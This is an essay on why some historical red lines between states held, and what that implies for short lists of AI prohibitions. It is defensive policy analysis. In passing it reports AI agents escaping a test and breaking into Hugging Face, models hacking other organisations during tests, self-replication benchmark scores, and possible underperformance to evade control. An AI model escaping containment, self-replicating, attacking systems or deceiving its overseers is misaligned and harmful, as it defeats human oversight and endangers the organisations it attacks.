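# What the history of red lines between states implies for minimal AI prohibitions

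## What red lines are and which AI prohibitions have been proposed

A red line between states is a limit that governments declare or agree nobody may cross, with consequences expected for anyone who does. Some have lasted for decades (no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945), while others failed within months. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, heads of government have proposed limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them want a short list of prohibitions that rivals such as the United States and China could accept while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The history of older red lines can help show which of these prohibitions could hold, if we can identify which features made the older lines last.

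### Kinds of line

The best-known modern red line is probably Barack Obama's warning in August 2012 that moving or using chemical weapons in Syria would change his calculation about American military action. A bright line is a red line clear enough that everyone involved can tell whether an act crosses it. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere drew a bright line, because whether a bomb exploded in the open air is not a matter of degree. A declaratory line exists only in statements, with no agreed means of checking or enforcing it. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, for example, but other governments cannot verify this.

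A treaty prohibition legally binds the states that ratify it and may provide for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright and has a permanent inspectorate in The Hague. A taboo is a prohibition that people believe is wrong to break, regardless of whether breaking it would be advantageous. Many scholars describe the non-use of nuclear weapons as a taboo. A single limit can take several of these forms at once. Poison gas is banned by treaty, many people feel a horror of it that strategic calculation doesn't explain, and Obama declared his own red line against its use.

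Writers on AI use the term a little differently from diplomats. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, defines AI red lines as internationally agreed prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit in any circumstances. The definition does not include consequences for a breach, and the campaign treats enforcement as a separate matter to negotiate. A diplomatic red line also threatens punishment after a breach, whereas *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a line that would oblige developers to prove before release that their system will stay behind it, because no fine can reverse a permanent loss of human control.

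Both texts distinguish bans on uses, which limit people, from bans on behaviours, which limit the AI system itself. Under a ban on a use, a police force may own software that can track everyone in a city but not run it. Under a ban on a behaviour, the system should refuse to help with a biological weapon however hard the user tries. The matching terms for relations between states are conduct line, a prohibition on what a state decides or does, and behaviour line, a prohibition on what an AI system does, whether or not anyone ordered it.

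### Why advocates want a short list

Minimal AI prohibitions are a short list of banned AI uses or behaviours that rival states might accept without agreeing on AI policy as a whole. For example, a government can accept a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons without taking a position on other uses of AI. The alternative is a general treaty such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024. Its rules are meant to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so a government that joins takes a position on AI across much of public life.

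The *Global Call*'s organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They argue that even governments divided by economic or geopolitical rivalry share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders, and that a few prohibitions at the extreme would not restrict safe innovation. They also argue that the longer states wait, the harder it will be, technically and politically, to intervene. The OECD-hosted essay adds that countries and companies put speed before safety when they fear losing the race, and that a common minimum standard would relieve that pressure where the harm would be greatest.

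The campaigners do want a treaty, with a short, clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

Their evidence that states could converge on a list is weaker than the argument. The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up each time: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. The governments they name as represented include Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and Canada. Researchers from American and "Eastern" AI companies attended, but the organisers mention no American or Chinese officials. States that agree on the risks may also not accept the same bans.

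### The main proposals

In March 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing under the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior researchers, and issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They proposed five lines, all of them behaviour lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, which includes building new systems of similar or greater ability;
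- take actions to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four.

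The prohibition on deception supports the others, since a safety test is worth little if the system can fool the testers. The words "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" determine what counts as a breach, but the scientists did not say how to measure any of them. They were more definite about enforcement. They proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds of capability or of compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They also proposed that access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules, and that developers carry the burden of proof. The scientists presented the list as open to additions. No government signed it, and the scientists spoke only for themselves.

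The *Global Call* followed on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent individuals and over 90 organisations have now signed. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and several senior Chinese figures, such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. The organisers also count 11 heads of state and ministers among the signatories, all of them former.

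The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines and make them operational, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but did not specify the lines. The organisers offer ten examples and endorse none, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Six concern uses: nuclear command and control, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, undisclosed impersonation of humans, harm to children, and superhuman persuasion of large populations. Four concern behaviours: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people cannot switch off after losing control of them. The list is hardly minimal. The item on children, for instance, includes mandatory impact assessments for any AI system that children use, which is ordinary product regulation.

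The route the organisers sketched also fell short of what the deadline required. They hoped that states would endorse some first lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define a verifiable set in Geneva in July, and that by December either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would launch them. Even if every step had gone to plan, the year would have ended with talks about a treaty, and the enforcement machinery would not yet have been set up.

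Serving leaders joined the debate with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched at the UN on 21 September 2026. (Frontier models are the most capable ones.) Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Russia was not on the list either, so the signatories included no permanent member of the Security Council and neither of the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China. Italy and Poland were also missing, according to DCNews in *22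 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico.

The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They asked governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb leaned toward a similar model but told Politico he wanted to keep the form open, so that nobody would reject the idea merely because it sat under the UN.

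The Call for Control contains no prohibitions. The closest it comes to a red line is its statement that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. The thresholds that would bring states together do not have values yet. Sitting leaders signed it, while the Global Call could not get such signatures, and I suspect the absence of prohibitions is part of the reason.

### Where the deadline stands

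As of early December 2026, the Global Call's deadline is almost certain to pass without the agreement it called for. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and companies for the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée. Developers who signed promised to disclose known risks, admit independent evaluators and set up ways to interrupt their systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). ABC Color describes duties to test, report and disclose, but no list of forbidden acts. Macron later counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories. CeSIA, which co-manages the Global Call, complained that the text is too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

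Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed an AI safety summit in Barbados by urging states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes a more modest request, for member states "to begin discussions". If states follow his one-year timetable, the date moves to late 2027, after Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026.

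A missed deadline is weak evidence about whether AI prohibitions would hold once states had agreed on them. Fifteen months was a short time to reach agreement, given that negotiators needed more than a decade for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Events in 2026 do suggest that governments find it easier to promise procedures than to accept bans.

### Five test lines

Five candidate prohibitions, here called the five test lines, cover most of the catastrophic risks on which the proposals overlap.

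1. No AI decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a conduct line, because a state chooses how to arrange its own command system. The Beijing scientists left it out, but the Global Call's organisers put it first among their examples, and the United States and China have both said that humans should keep this decision. Guterres told the Security Council in November that it must rest with human beings alone, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also called the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications a recipe for catastrophe. The test line is narrower than that: it leaves AI free to sort radar data or draft options.

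2. No AI system copying and sustaining itself outside human control. "Sustaining" means that the system keeps itself running, for example by obtaining its own computing power. A program that copies its files to a second machine on its owner's instructions has not crossed the line. The Beijing scientists and the Global Call's organisers both bundle self-copying with self-improvement, which is a different kind of act and belongs under the fifth line.

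3. No AI help in building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Governments have come some way towards this one. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that AI able to help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The United States signed and China did not. Recognising a risk is still not a prohibition, and the passage covers neither nuclear weapons nor help given to states.

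4. No autonomous AI attack on critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, hospitals, payment systems and the like. The Beijing scientists set their version at serious financial loss, while the Global Call's organisers would forbid the uncontrolled release of agents capable of such disruption, which catches the developer before any attack happens. Events have already come close. Stubb and Støre cited a recent attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

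5. No training or automated self-improvement beyond a set limit without authorisation. None of the proposals has this in quite these words. It joins the Beijing scientists' ban on unapproved self-improvement to their demand that governments register large training runs. It works as a permit rule, so the same training run is lawful with approval and a breach without it, and somebody has to choose the number at which the rule starts.

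Lethal autonomous weapons are the most obvious omission. They have had their own UN talks for years, and on 21 November 2026 states extended those talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others. A prohibition that leading military powers openly resist is not a minimal one, whatever its merits. The Beijing line on power-seeking is omitted because nobody has settled whether it should cover cases like the one in the OECD-hosted essay, where a system increases its power by acquiring more computing power to finish a harmless task. Copying, by contrast, involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

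Five features of older red lines are relevant to how these proposed prohibitions would fare. A line is salient when it stands out to all sides as a stopping point without negotiation. A clear threshold sets the measured point on a continuous scale where a prohibition begins. Detectability is the chance that others learn of a breach in time to respond. Compliance is easy when a state gives up little that it wants by keeping to the line. Rivals share an interest in a line when each would be worse off if either crossed it.

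Red lines for AI raise two difficulties that most older lines between states did not raise in this form. Private companies build the most capable systems, so a government would have to answer for firms it may only partly control. A line on how AI systems behave can also be crossed without anyone deciding to cross it.

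## How scholars explain why some lines held and others failed

Scholars have compared past limits on war and weapons to find out why some lasted. Some study norms, which are shared rules about how states should behave. Others study threats, where one state warns another not to cross a line, or arms control, where states agree to restrain themselves. All three kinds of research are relevant to an AI prohibition, which would probably start as an agreement but would need norms and threats to last.

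### Norms, threats and agreements

Legro (1997) argued in *Which norms matter?* that norms do matter in world politics, though often less than their advocates claimed. He was responding to a dispute between scholars who thought norms central and others who thought them close to irrelevant. On his account, a norm should be strongest when it tells states precisely what to do (specificity), has been in force for a long time and survived challenges (durability), and is widely endorsed in treaties and diplomacy (concordance).

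He tested this on three limits that the powers took into the Second World War, which covered submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas. The organisational culture of a state's armed forces, meaning the way of fighting that each service had trained and planned for, was a better predictor of what the state did than the strength of the norm. For example, an air force built around bombers was inclined to bomb cities regardless of what diplomats had agreed.

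Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studied rivals who want what lies behind a line but want to avoid war. Their usual method is the fait accompli, in which a state takes a limited gain without permission and hopes the other side will give way. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), Altman compared it to a thief who grabs a wallet and bets that the owner will not attack to get it back.

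Four weaknesses in a red line invite rivals to exploit it. A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes it from other places it could have been drawn, and imprecise if its exact location is unclear. It is incomplete if there is a way around it, and unverifiable if nobody can establish that a rival has crossed it. In the Berlin crisis of 1948–49, one of Altman's two case studies, both sides used gaps to act without attacking anyone. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city, and the Western powers flew supplies over the blockade.

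Altman also listed every seizure of a small piece of territory since 1918. Two-thirds were of grey areas, either islands lying between two countries or ambiguous stretches of border. Of the 36 island seizures he counted, only the one in the Falklands led to war.

An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, points out that most of these cases involve small islands or rugged, thinly populated land, so they may be weak evidence about lines that protect something vital. A review in South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, concluded that the theory largely fails for India and Pakistan because both are willing to use force. Pakistani troops slipped across the Line of Control at Kargil in 1999 without firing, and India attacked them as soon as it found them, which shows that a defender can still choose to fight when a rival exploits a gap in a line.

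Altman warned that "a clear declaratory policy is no panacea". He preferred tripwires, such as the Western troops stationed in West Berlin, whom an attacker would have had to fight to take the city.

The choice of line also matters. Altman and Miller examined governments that try to stop another state from getting nuclear weapons. Such a government can draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and its choice affects how far the other state can advance without punishment. The fifth test line, a limit on AI training, would raise the same problem.

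Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want a limit, which they decide by weighing a weapon's military value against its horribleness, including cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of setting off a crisis or an arms race. Feasibility is whether the limit can work once states want it. That depends on how clearly it separates permitted from forbidden acts, whether armed forces can comply with it in practice, whether other states can verify this, and how many states have to take part.

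Scharre and Lamberth's criteria build on earlier lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts, who named six factors, and Rebecca Crootof, who named eight. All three lists put a weapon's effectiveness at or near the top.

Legal form seems to make little difference. States broke a binding treaty when they used gas in the First World War, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs with no written agreement. On this account, states observed limits during wars mostly because they feared the enemy would respond in kind.

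### Where the accounts agree

All of these scholars value clarity, though they use different terms for it. Legro calls it specificity, while Scharre and Lamberth praise rules as simple as "no gas". Altman divides clarity into two properties, which match the distinction between salience and a clear threshold. For example, a speed limit of 63 kilometres an hour is precise but arbitrary, so a driver who wanted 65 could easily argue for it.

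Detectability appears on Altman's list and on Scharre and Lamberth's, but it is not one of Legro's three properties. Ease of compliance corresponds to military value and to whether armed forces can follow a rule in practice. Legro's finding about military culture also supports this factor, since a limit is harder to accept for a service that has built its plans around breaking it. Shared interest is closest to horribleness combined with fear of retaliation. Concordance is a weaker version of shared interest, because governments can endorse a rule in public without wanting it.

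Some criteria do not fit any of the five features. One is whether a ban is complete. The 1899 ban on gas covered gas fired in projectiles but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used that loophole in the First World War. Another is the number of states that must agree, which is currently small for the most advanced AI. A third is the age of the rule. AI lines are new, but a new rule can build on an old one. Modern bans on chemical and biological weapons drew on ancient prohibitions of poison, and a ban on AI help with such weapons could draw on those bans.

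The table lists eight cases from Scharre and Lamberth's survey, with their judgements of the outcomes. The last two columns show how the five features apply to their account of each case, though another reader might code a few cases differently.

| Line | Outcome | Features it clearly had | Features it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossbows against Christians, 1139 | Failed | Detectability | Cheap compliance |
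| No bombing of undefended cities, 1907 | Failed | Detectability | Clear threshold, cheap compliance |
| Limits on submarine warfare, 1930 and 1936 | Collapsed in war | Detectability | Cheap compliance |
| No gas or germs in war, 1925 | Largely held in Second World War battles | Salience, shared interest | Cheap compliance, in part |
| No nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Held | Salience, cheap compliance | None obvious |
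| No biological weapons, 1972 | Generally held, with exceptions | Salience | Detectability |
| Limits on missile defences, 1972 | Held in the Cold War, then collapsed | Detectability, shared interest | Salience, and later shared interest |
| No blinding lasers, 1995 | Held | Salience, cheap compliance | None obvious |

Every line that failed outright required armies to give up something they badly wanted to do. Everyone could see the breaches, so easy detection alone was not enough to make these lines hold.

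### How much the cases prove

The evidence is too thin to treat the table as a formula. Scharre and Lamberth's full survey has 44 entries. They judge that 29 succeeded at least partly, six failed, and six worked for a while before lapsing. For the remaining three, all ancient, nobody knows whether armies obeyed. Any claim about what makes lines fail therefore depends on about a dozen cases.

The entries are also not independent. Limits on chemical weapons, for instance, appear four times, and the paper argues that one success makes the next more likely. The period also matters. Five of the six outright failures date from before 1945, when the great powers fought each other directly, and most of the successes came later, when they did not. Some later lines may have held because of their design and others because no world war tested them.

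Hindsight is another problem. Scholars knew how each case ended before they described its features, so they can easily find vagueness in a rule that failed and simplicity in one that lasted. Scharre and Lamberth, for example, argue that complete bans do better than rules about particular uses, though they acknowledge that the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions look simple only because the drafters put the complications into the definitions. They also suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have worked where rules on their use did not. But states discussed a complete ban in 1899 and again in 1921–22 and never ratified one, so the simpler rule may have been one that naval powers would not accept.

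The definition of success is also loose. The survey rates the 2008 ban on cluster munitions as generally successful, although the United States, Russia and China never signed it and Russia and Ukraine have both openly used the weapons (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, 2026). Scharre and Lamberth quote Crootof's view that a ban is hard to call successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out, and by that standard this ban's success is doubtful. Ratings also go out of date. Scharre and Lamberth counted the American and Russian limits on nuclear launchers as a success in 2022, but the last treaty setting those limits, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

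Some red lines prohibited things that few states wanted to do. The seabed treaty held, but few governments had a pressing reason to put nuclear weapons there, and the same is true of weapons on the moon. Scharre and Lamberth say that bans on taking war into new places worked only where the rule was clear and the military value was low. Such a ban can still be worth having, because it removes a source of suspicion and can stop interest from growing later. But its survival gives almost no evidence that it would hold if states had a strong reason to break it.

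Finally, a single case often has too many explanations. In the Second World War, the line between using gas and not using it was clear, armies feared retaliation and thought gas cruel, and many officers doubted that it was useful. Any of these might have been enough to explain the restraint. A historian can show that all of them were present, but not how much each one mattered.

Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The researchers conclude that nothing slows the collapse of treaties without enforcement. But their data cover how states designed treaties, not which treaties lasted. New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles both had thorough inspections and have both ended, while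 the 1899 ban on expanding bullets survives with no formal verification.

They also give two conflicting explanations of when verification appears. They first say that it needs mutual trust, and later that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. The second explanation fits the American and Soviet cases better, and it is more encouraging for AI, given how little Washington and Beijing trust each other.

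Legal force and the ability to see breaches are not enough by themselves to make a limit hold. States abandoned limits on submarine warfare and bombing despite both, so an AI treaty could have both and still collapse.

Restraint is also stronger evidence that a prohibition works when states are under pressure to break it. The gas ban is therefore better evidence than the seabed treaty, because the belligerents of the Second World War had gas and reasons to use it.

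A line can fail even though its wording stays the same, because the interests behind it change. The 1972 limits on missile defences lasted while the United States and the Soviet Union each feared an arms race in defences and missiles. The United States left in 2002, when it worried more about other countries. Gould-Davies, writing about Western policy towards Russia, argues that red lines are almost never fixed features of a state's foreign policy. What a government declares unacceptable can change quickly. Features such as shared interest can therefore change during the life of a line, and someone has to keep checking whether they still hold.

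Altman used declassified documents to trace how governments in the Berlin and Cuban missile crises looked for gaps in each other's lines. This evidence shows the process directly, so it does not depend on counting outcomes. The five features are likewise most useful as questions about where a rival would push against a proposed AI line and what would stop it. Forty-four uneven cases cannot support combining the features into a score or a probability that a line will hold.

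### Whether nuclear history applies to AI

Many writers on AI governance reason from nuclear arms control. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are the wrong comparison. Governments built them for war, in large, conspicuous facilities, using materials that are hard to make. AI is a general-purpose technology that companies sell to everyone. The objection depends on the premises that no firm boundary separates civilian from military AI, that AI is easy to copy, and that giving it up would cost a great deal of money.

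Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defend the nuclear comparison but admit it is imperfect. They choose it because the dangers are of similar scale, because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks they could both rely on, and because people in AI already have intuitions about deterrence. The last reason makes the comparison convenient but not accurate. The record of superpower cooperation is a better reason, although much of that cooperation relied on physical measurement. Inspectors could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell banned Soviet SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that no comparable test can reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

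They also repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison listed in 2023: private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and needs little infrastructure, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. However, training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, even though running a finished model takes far fewer.

The first premise, about the missing civilian boundary, is true, but it rules out only a ban on AI as a whole and leaves room for bans on particular uses. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and they agree that "no AI" would be as hopeless a rule as "no industrialisation" would have been in the late nineteenth century. But states of that period did limit particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, while factories and chemical plants kept operating.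 Where those limits failed, it was because weapons such as bombers and submarines were hard to use within the rules, not because the technology had civilian uses. The first test line, on nuclear launch decisions, needs no boundary between civilian and military AI because it restricts only what a state's own command system may do.

Copying is a more serious problem, because a trained AI model is a set of files, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is hard to hide and harder to duplicate. The usual reply is that governments could in principle limit AI training by controlling the supply of chips. The most advanced chips depend on a supply chain with a few chokepoints. In 2020 the United States used one of these to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan. It could do this because the factories there used American equipment.

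Control over chips helps mainly with the fifth test line. It does little about a model that has already leaked, and such a leak would most endanger the lines on self-copying, help with weapons and attacks on infrastructure. It may also weaken with time. Scharre and Lamberth note that more efficient methods could reduce the computing power needed, and that export controls push the countries they target to build their own chip industries.

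The financial cost of a prohibition depends on what it prohibits. Banning AI from launching nuclear weapons would not lose any company customers. Requiring permits for large training runs could delay the products that the leading firms depend on, which would also affect their governments. Péczeli (2024), writing in *The Washington Quarterly*, argues that states can adapt arms control to manage competition in emerging technologies, but not to limit their development. If she is right, arms control cannot provide the limit on development that the fifth test line requires.

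A broader reply is that the useful lessons are about lines in general and have little to do with uranium and plutonium. Most of the 44 entries in Scharre and Lamberth's survey do not involve nuclear weapons, and Altman's work on grey areas is mostly about land. A vague rule invites testing, whether the rule is about borders, bombers or computer programs. This reply seems partly right, but relying less on the nuclear example leaves less reason for optimism. Scharre and Lamberth think the closest match to AI is the militarisation of industrial technology around 1900. Leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 of the years between 1874 and 1938, and several of the limits they agreed did not survive the wars that followed.

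Tefera and colleagues see a closer parallel in biological weapons, which, like military AI, rely on civilian equipment and knowledge. They warn that military AI could also end up with treaties that states sign but nobody verifies.

Careful drafting can partly protect rules from rapid technical change. Scharre and Lamberth argue that rules written in advance do better when they address what a weapon is meant to do and leave out technical details that will change. The ban on blinding lasers, for example, covers lasers meant to blind people permanently but permits lasers that only dazzle them. The fourth test line, on attacks against infrastructure, follows this approach more closely than the fifth, which depends on a number that engineering advances could make obsolete before diplomats agree on it.

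## Salience and whether an AI line would stand out

The idea of salience comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how enemies bargain. In the Second World War, the powers fighting in Europe refrained from using gas on the battlefield without negotiating any limit beyond the 1925 ban. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argued that the simplicity of the limit helped them keep to it. "Some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances, whereas "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous".

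An army could instead have used gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these limits might have been fairer. But each side would have had to guess which limit the other had in mind, and a wrong guess might have ended the restraint altogether.

Schelling explained the difference with percentages. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there. If she retreats to 49, the other side will expect her to keep sliding, because 49 is just as exact but gives her no reason to stop. A difference in kind is easier to hold than a difference in degree because it gives a reason to stop. In passages from his later book *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling asks why a country that had allowed itself ten nuclear weapons would stop at ten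 and not eleven or twenty.

Schelling also proposed a test. Several people separately write down a limit on nuclear weapons, and they win a prize only if all their answers match. He predicted that anyone who wrote a complicated limit would match few others, if any.

Schelling claimed only that his theory shows where to look for terms that rivals might accept, not how likely they are to accept them. He was also thinking mainly of enemies who could barely communicate, whereas diplomats would negotiate an AI line in writing. He thought salience mattered less when the parties could talk, but that it still had some influence. It would probably become more important after the agreement was signed, when one side did something the drafters had not foreseen and the other had to decide quickly whether to treat it as a breach.

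### Where salience comes from

Some limits stand out because of a physical difference, such as a river, a coastline or a nuclear explosion. Schelling doubted that physics was enough even in the nuclear case. By the late 1950s armies had nuclear weapons small enough to be considered a form of artillery, and their effects gave no obvious place to stop. He argued that a tradition of treating nuclear weapons as different set them apart. A line on AI would have little physical difference to rest on, since a forbidden model and a permitted one can run on the same chips.

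Other limits rest on a difference in kind. An artillery shell can kill as horribly as gas, but people class gas with poison. During the French war in Indochina, the United States supplied equipment but no troops. Everyone could recognise that limit, even though more equipment might have helped the French as much as more men. An AI line could draw on the difference between people and machines and on the existing class of forbidden weapons.

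A shared memory can also make a line stand out. Schelling thought the American decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea set a precedent that added to the memory of Hiroshima and strengthened every later inhibition against using them. He wrote that if Washington had wanted to be free to use them later, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without any military need.

AI's closest equivalent to such a memory is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The leaders behind the Call for Control, including Finland's president, cited such events, but the events do not make it obvious where to draw a line. A government could conclude from them that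 it should ban autonomous attacks, keep cyber tests off the internet or make companies report incidents sooner.

Governments can strengthen or weaken an existing distinction. Schelling suggested that using nuclear explosives for earth-moving would have eroded the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, while even lengthy talks about a test ban would have reinforced it. Officials would similarly weaken an AI line if they described a model inside a nuclear command system as just another piece of software.

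### Which of the five test lines stand out

The line on nuclear launch has the strongest case for being salient, because "A human decides on nuclear use" separates decisions by who makes them and contains no quantity to argue over.

The line is less clear in practice than in wording. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports the conclusions of 76 experts from 16 countries who met in London in December 2025 to discuss AI red lines. Participants warned that it will always be hard to tell whether a human is only "rubber-stamping" a step that a model proposed. Fast AI analysis could also shorten the time for a decision until human oversight means very little. These problems are a reason to prefer the bare rule that AI may not decide to the popular phrase "meaningful human control", which invites the same argument as "some gas" because someone has to say how much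 control is meaningful.

The ability to self-replicate develops in stages, even though it too sounds like a difference in kind. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, is meant to detect this ability as it emerges. The institute's researchers define autonomous replication as an AI system's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. This requires several separate skills, including obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*.

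The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks basic precursor skills separately from simplified self-replication tasks. Two leading models reached a 60 per cent success rate on the self-replication tests, according to Hyperight, a technology site. The law firm CMS noted in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that the institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. These results are a year old and models have improved since, so scores are probably higher now.

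A treaty that banned the ability would have to pick a point on that rising curve, and 60 per cent is no more natural a threshold than 50 or 80. Success on simplified tasks also doesn't show that a system could survive on the open internet. The second test line avoids some of these problems because it bans the act, and whether a copy is running where nobody authorised it is closer to a yes-or-no question. But if an agent started a second copy inside its own developer's cloud account without asking, people would disagree about whether that counted. "No copy on a machine whose owner has not agreed" would stand out more, but it would miss a system that rented a server like any other customer.

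The line on weapons gets its salience from older bans. Several participants in the London workshop wanted to tie it to the existing treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, partly by asking courts to apply those treaties to AI, because they feared that a newly negotiated text would be weaker. The category of weapon is clear enough, but it is harder to say how much help from AI should be banned. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Since AI systems already give some help, states would have to ban "substantial" help and then argue about what counts as substantial.

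The fourth line also rests on a category, protected targets. The Red Cross code that many countries accepted before the Second World War specified how to mark a hospital's roof so that pilots could recognize it from the air. Computer networks have no such mark, and states would need to agree on a list of protected ones. They could easily disagree about whether a platform like Hugging Face belongs on it.

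The workshop discussed a simpler rule, under which AI could recommend actions in power, water or financial systems but never carry them out without a human. Like the nuclear line, it depends on the difference between a person and a machine. It would also forbid much harmless automation, so some governments would resist it.

The limit on training and self-improvement has the least salience because it is a matter of degree, whether negotiators measure it by computing power or something else. Workshop participants noted that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, which makes any limit look arbitrary. They also discussed banning systems that update their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in real time. That ban would rest on a difference in kind, but it would not cover the ordinary case in which one model helps engineers build the next.

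Campaigners have nevertheless moved towards this target. In their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

Anthropic has set itself such a limit. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. Two weeks is arbitrary, but it is a round period that competitors could copy with little discussion, just as negotiators settle on 50 per cent.

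### Superintelligence and loss of control

A ban on superintelligence has the all-or-none form that Schelling recommended. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill for one in September 2026, and two American legislators, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, have announced their own. But people mean different things by "superintelligence," which makes such a ban difficult to define.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, describes it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. The Future Society uses the word for systems much more capable than the most capable humans in most or all domains. A model that outperformed every living scientist and obeyed its operators would be superintelligent under The Future Society's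 definition but not under Miotti's.

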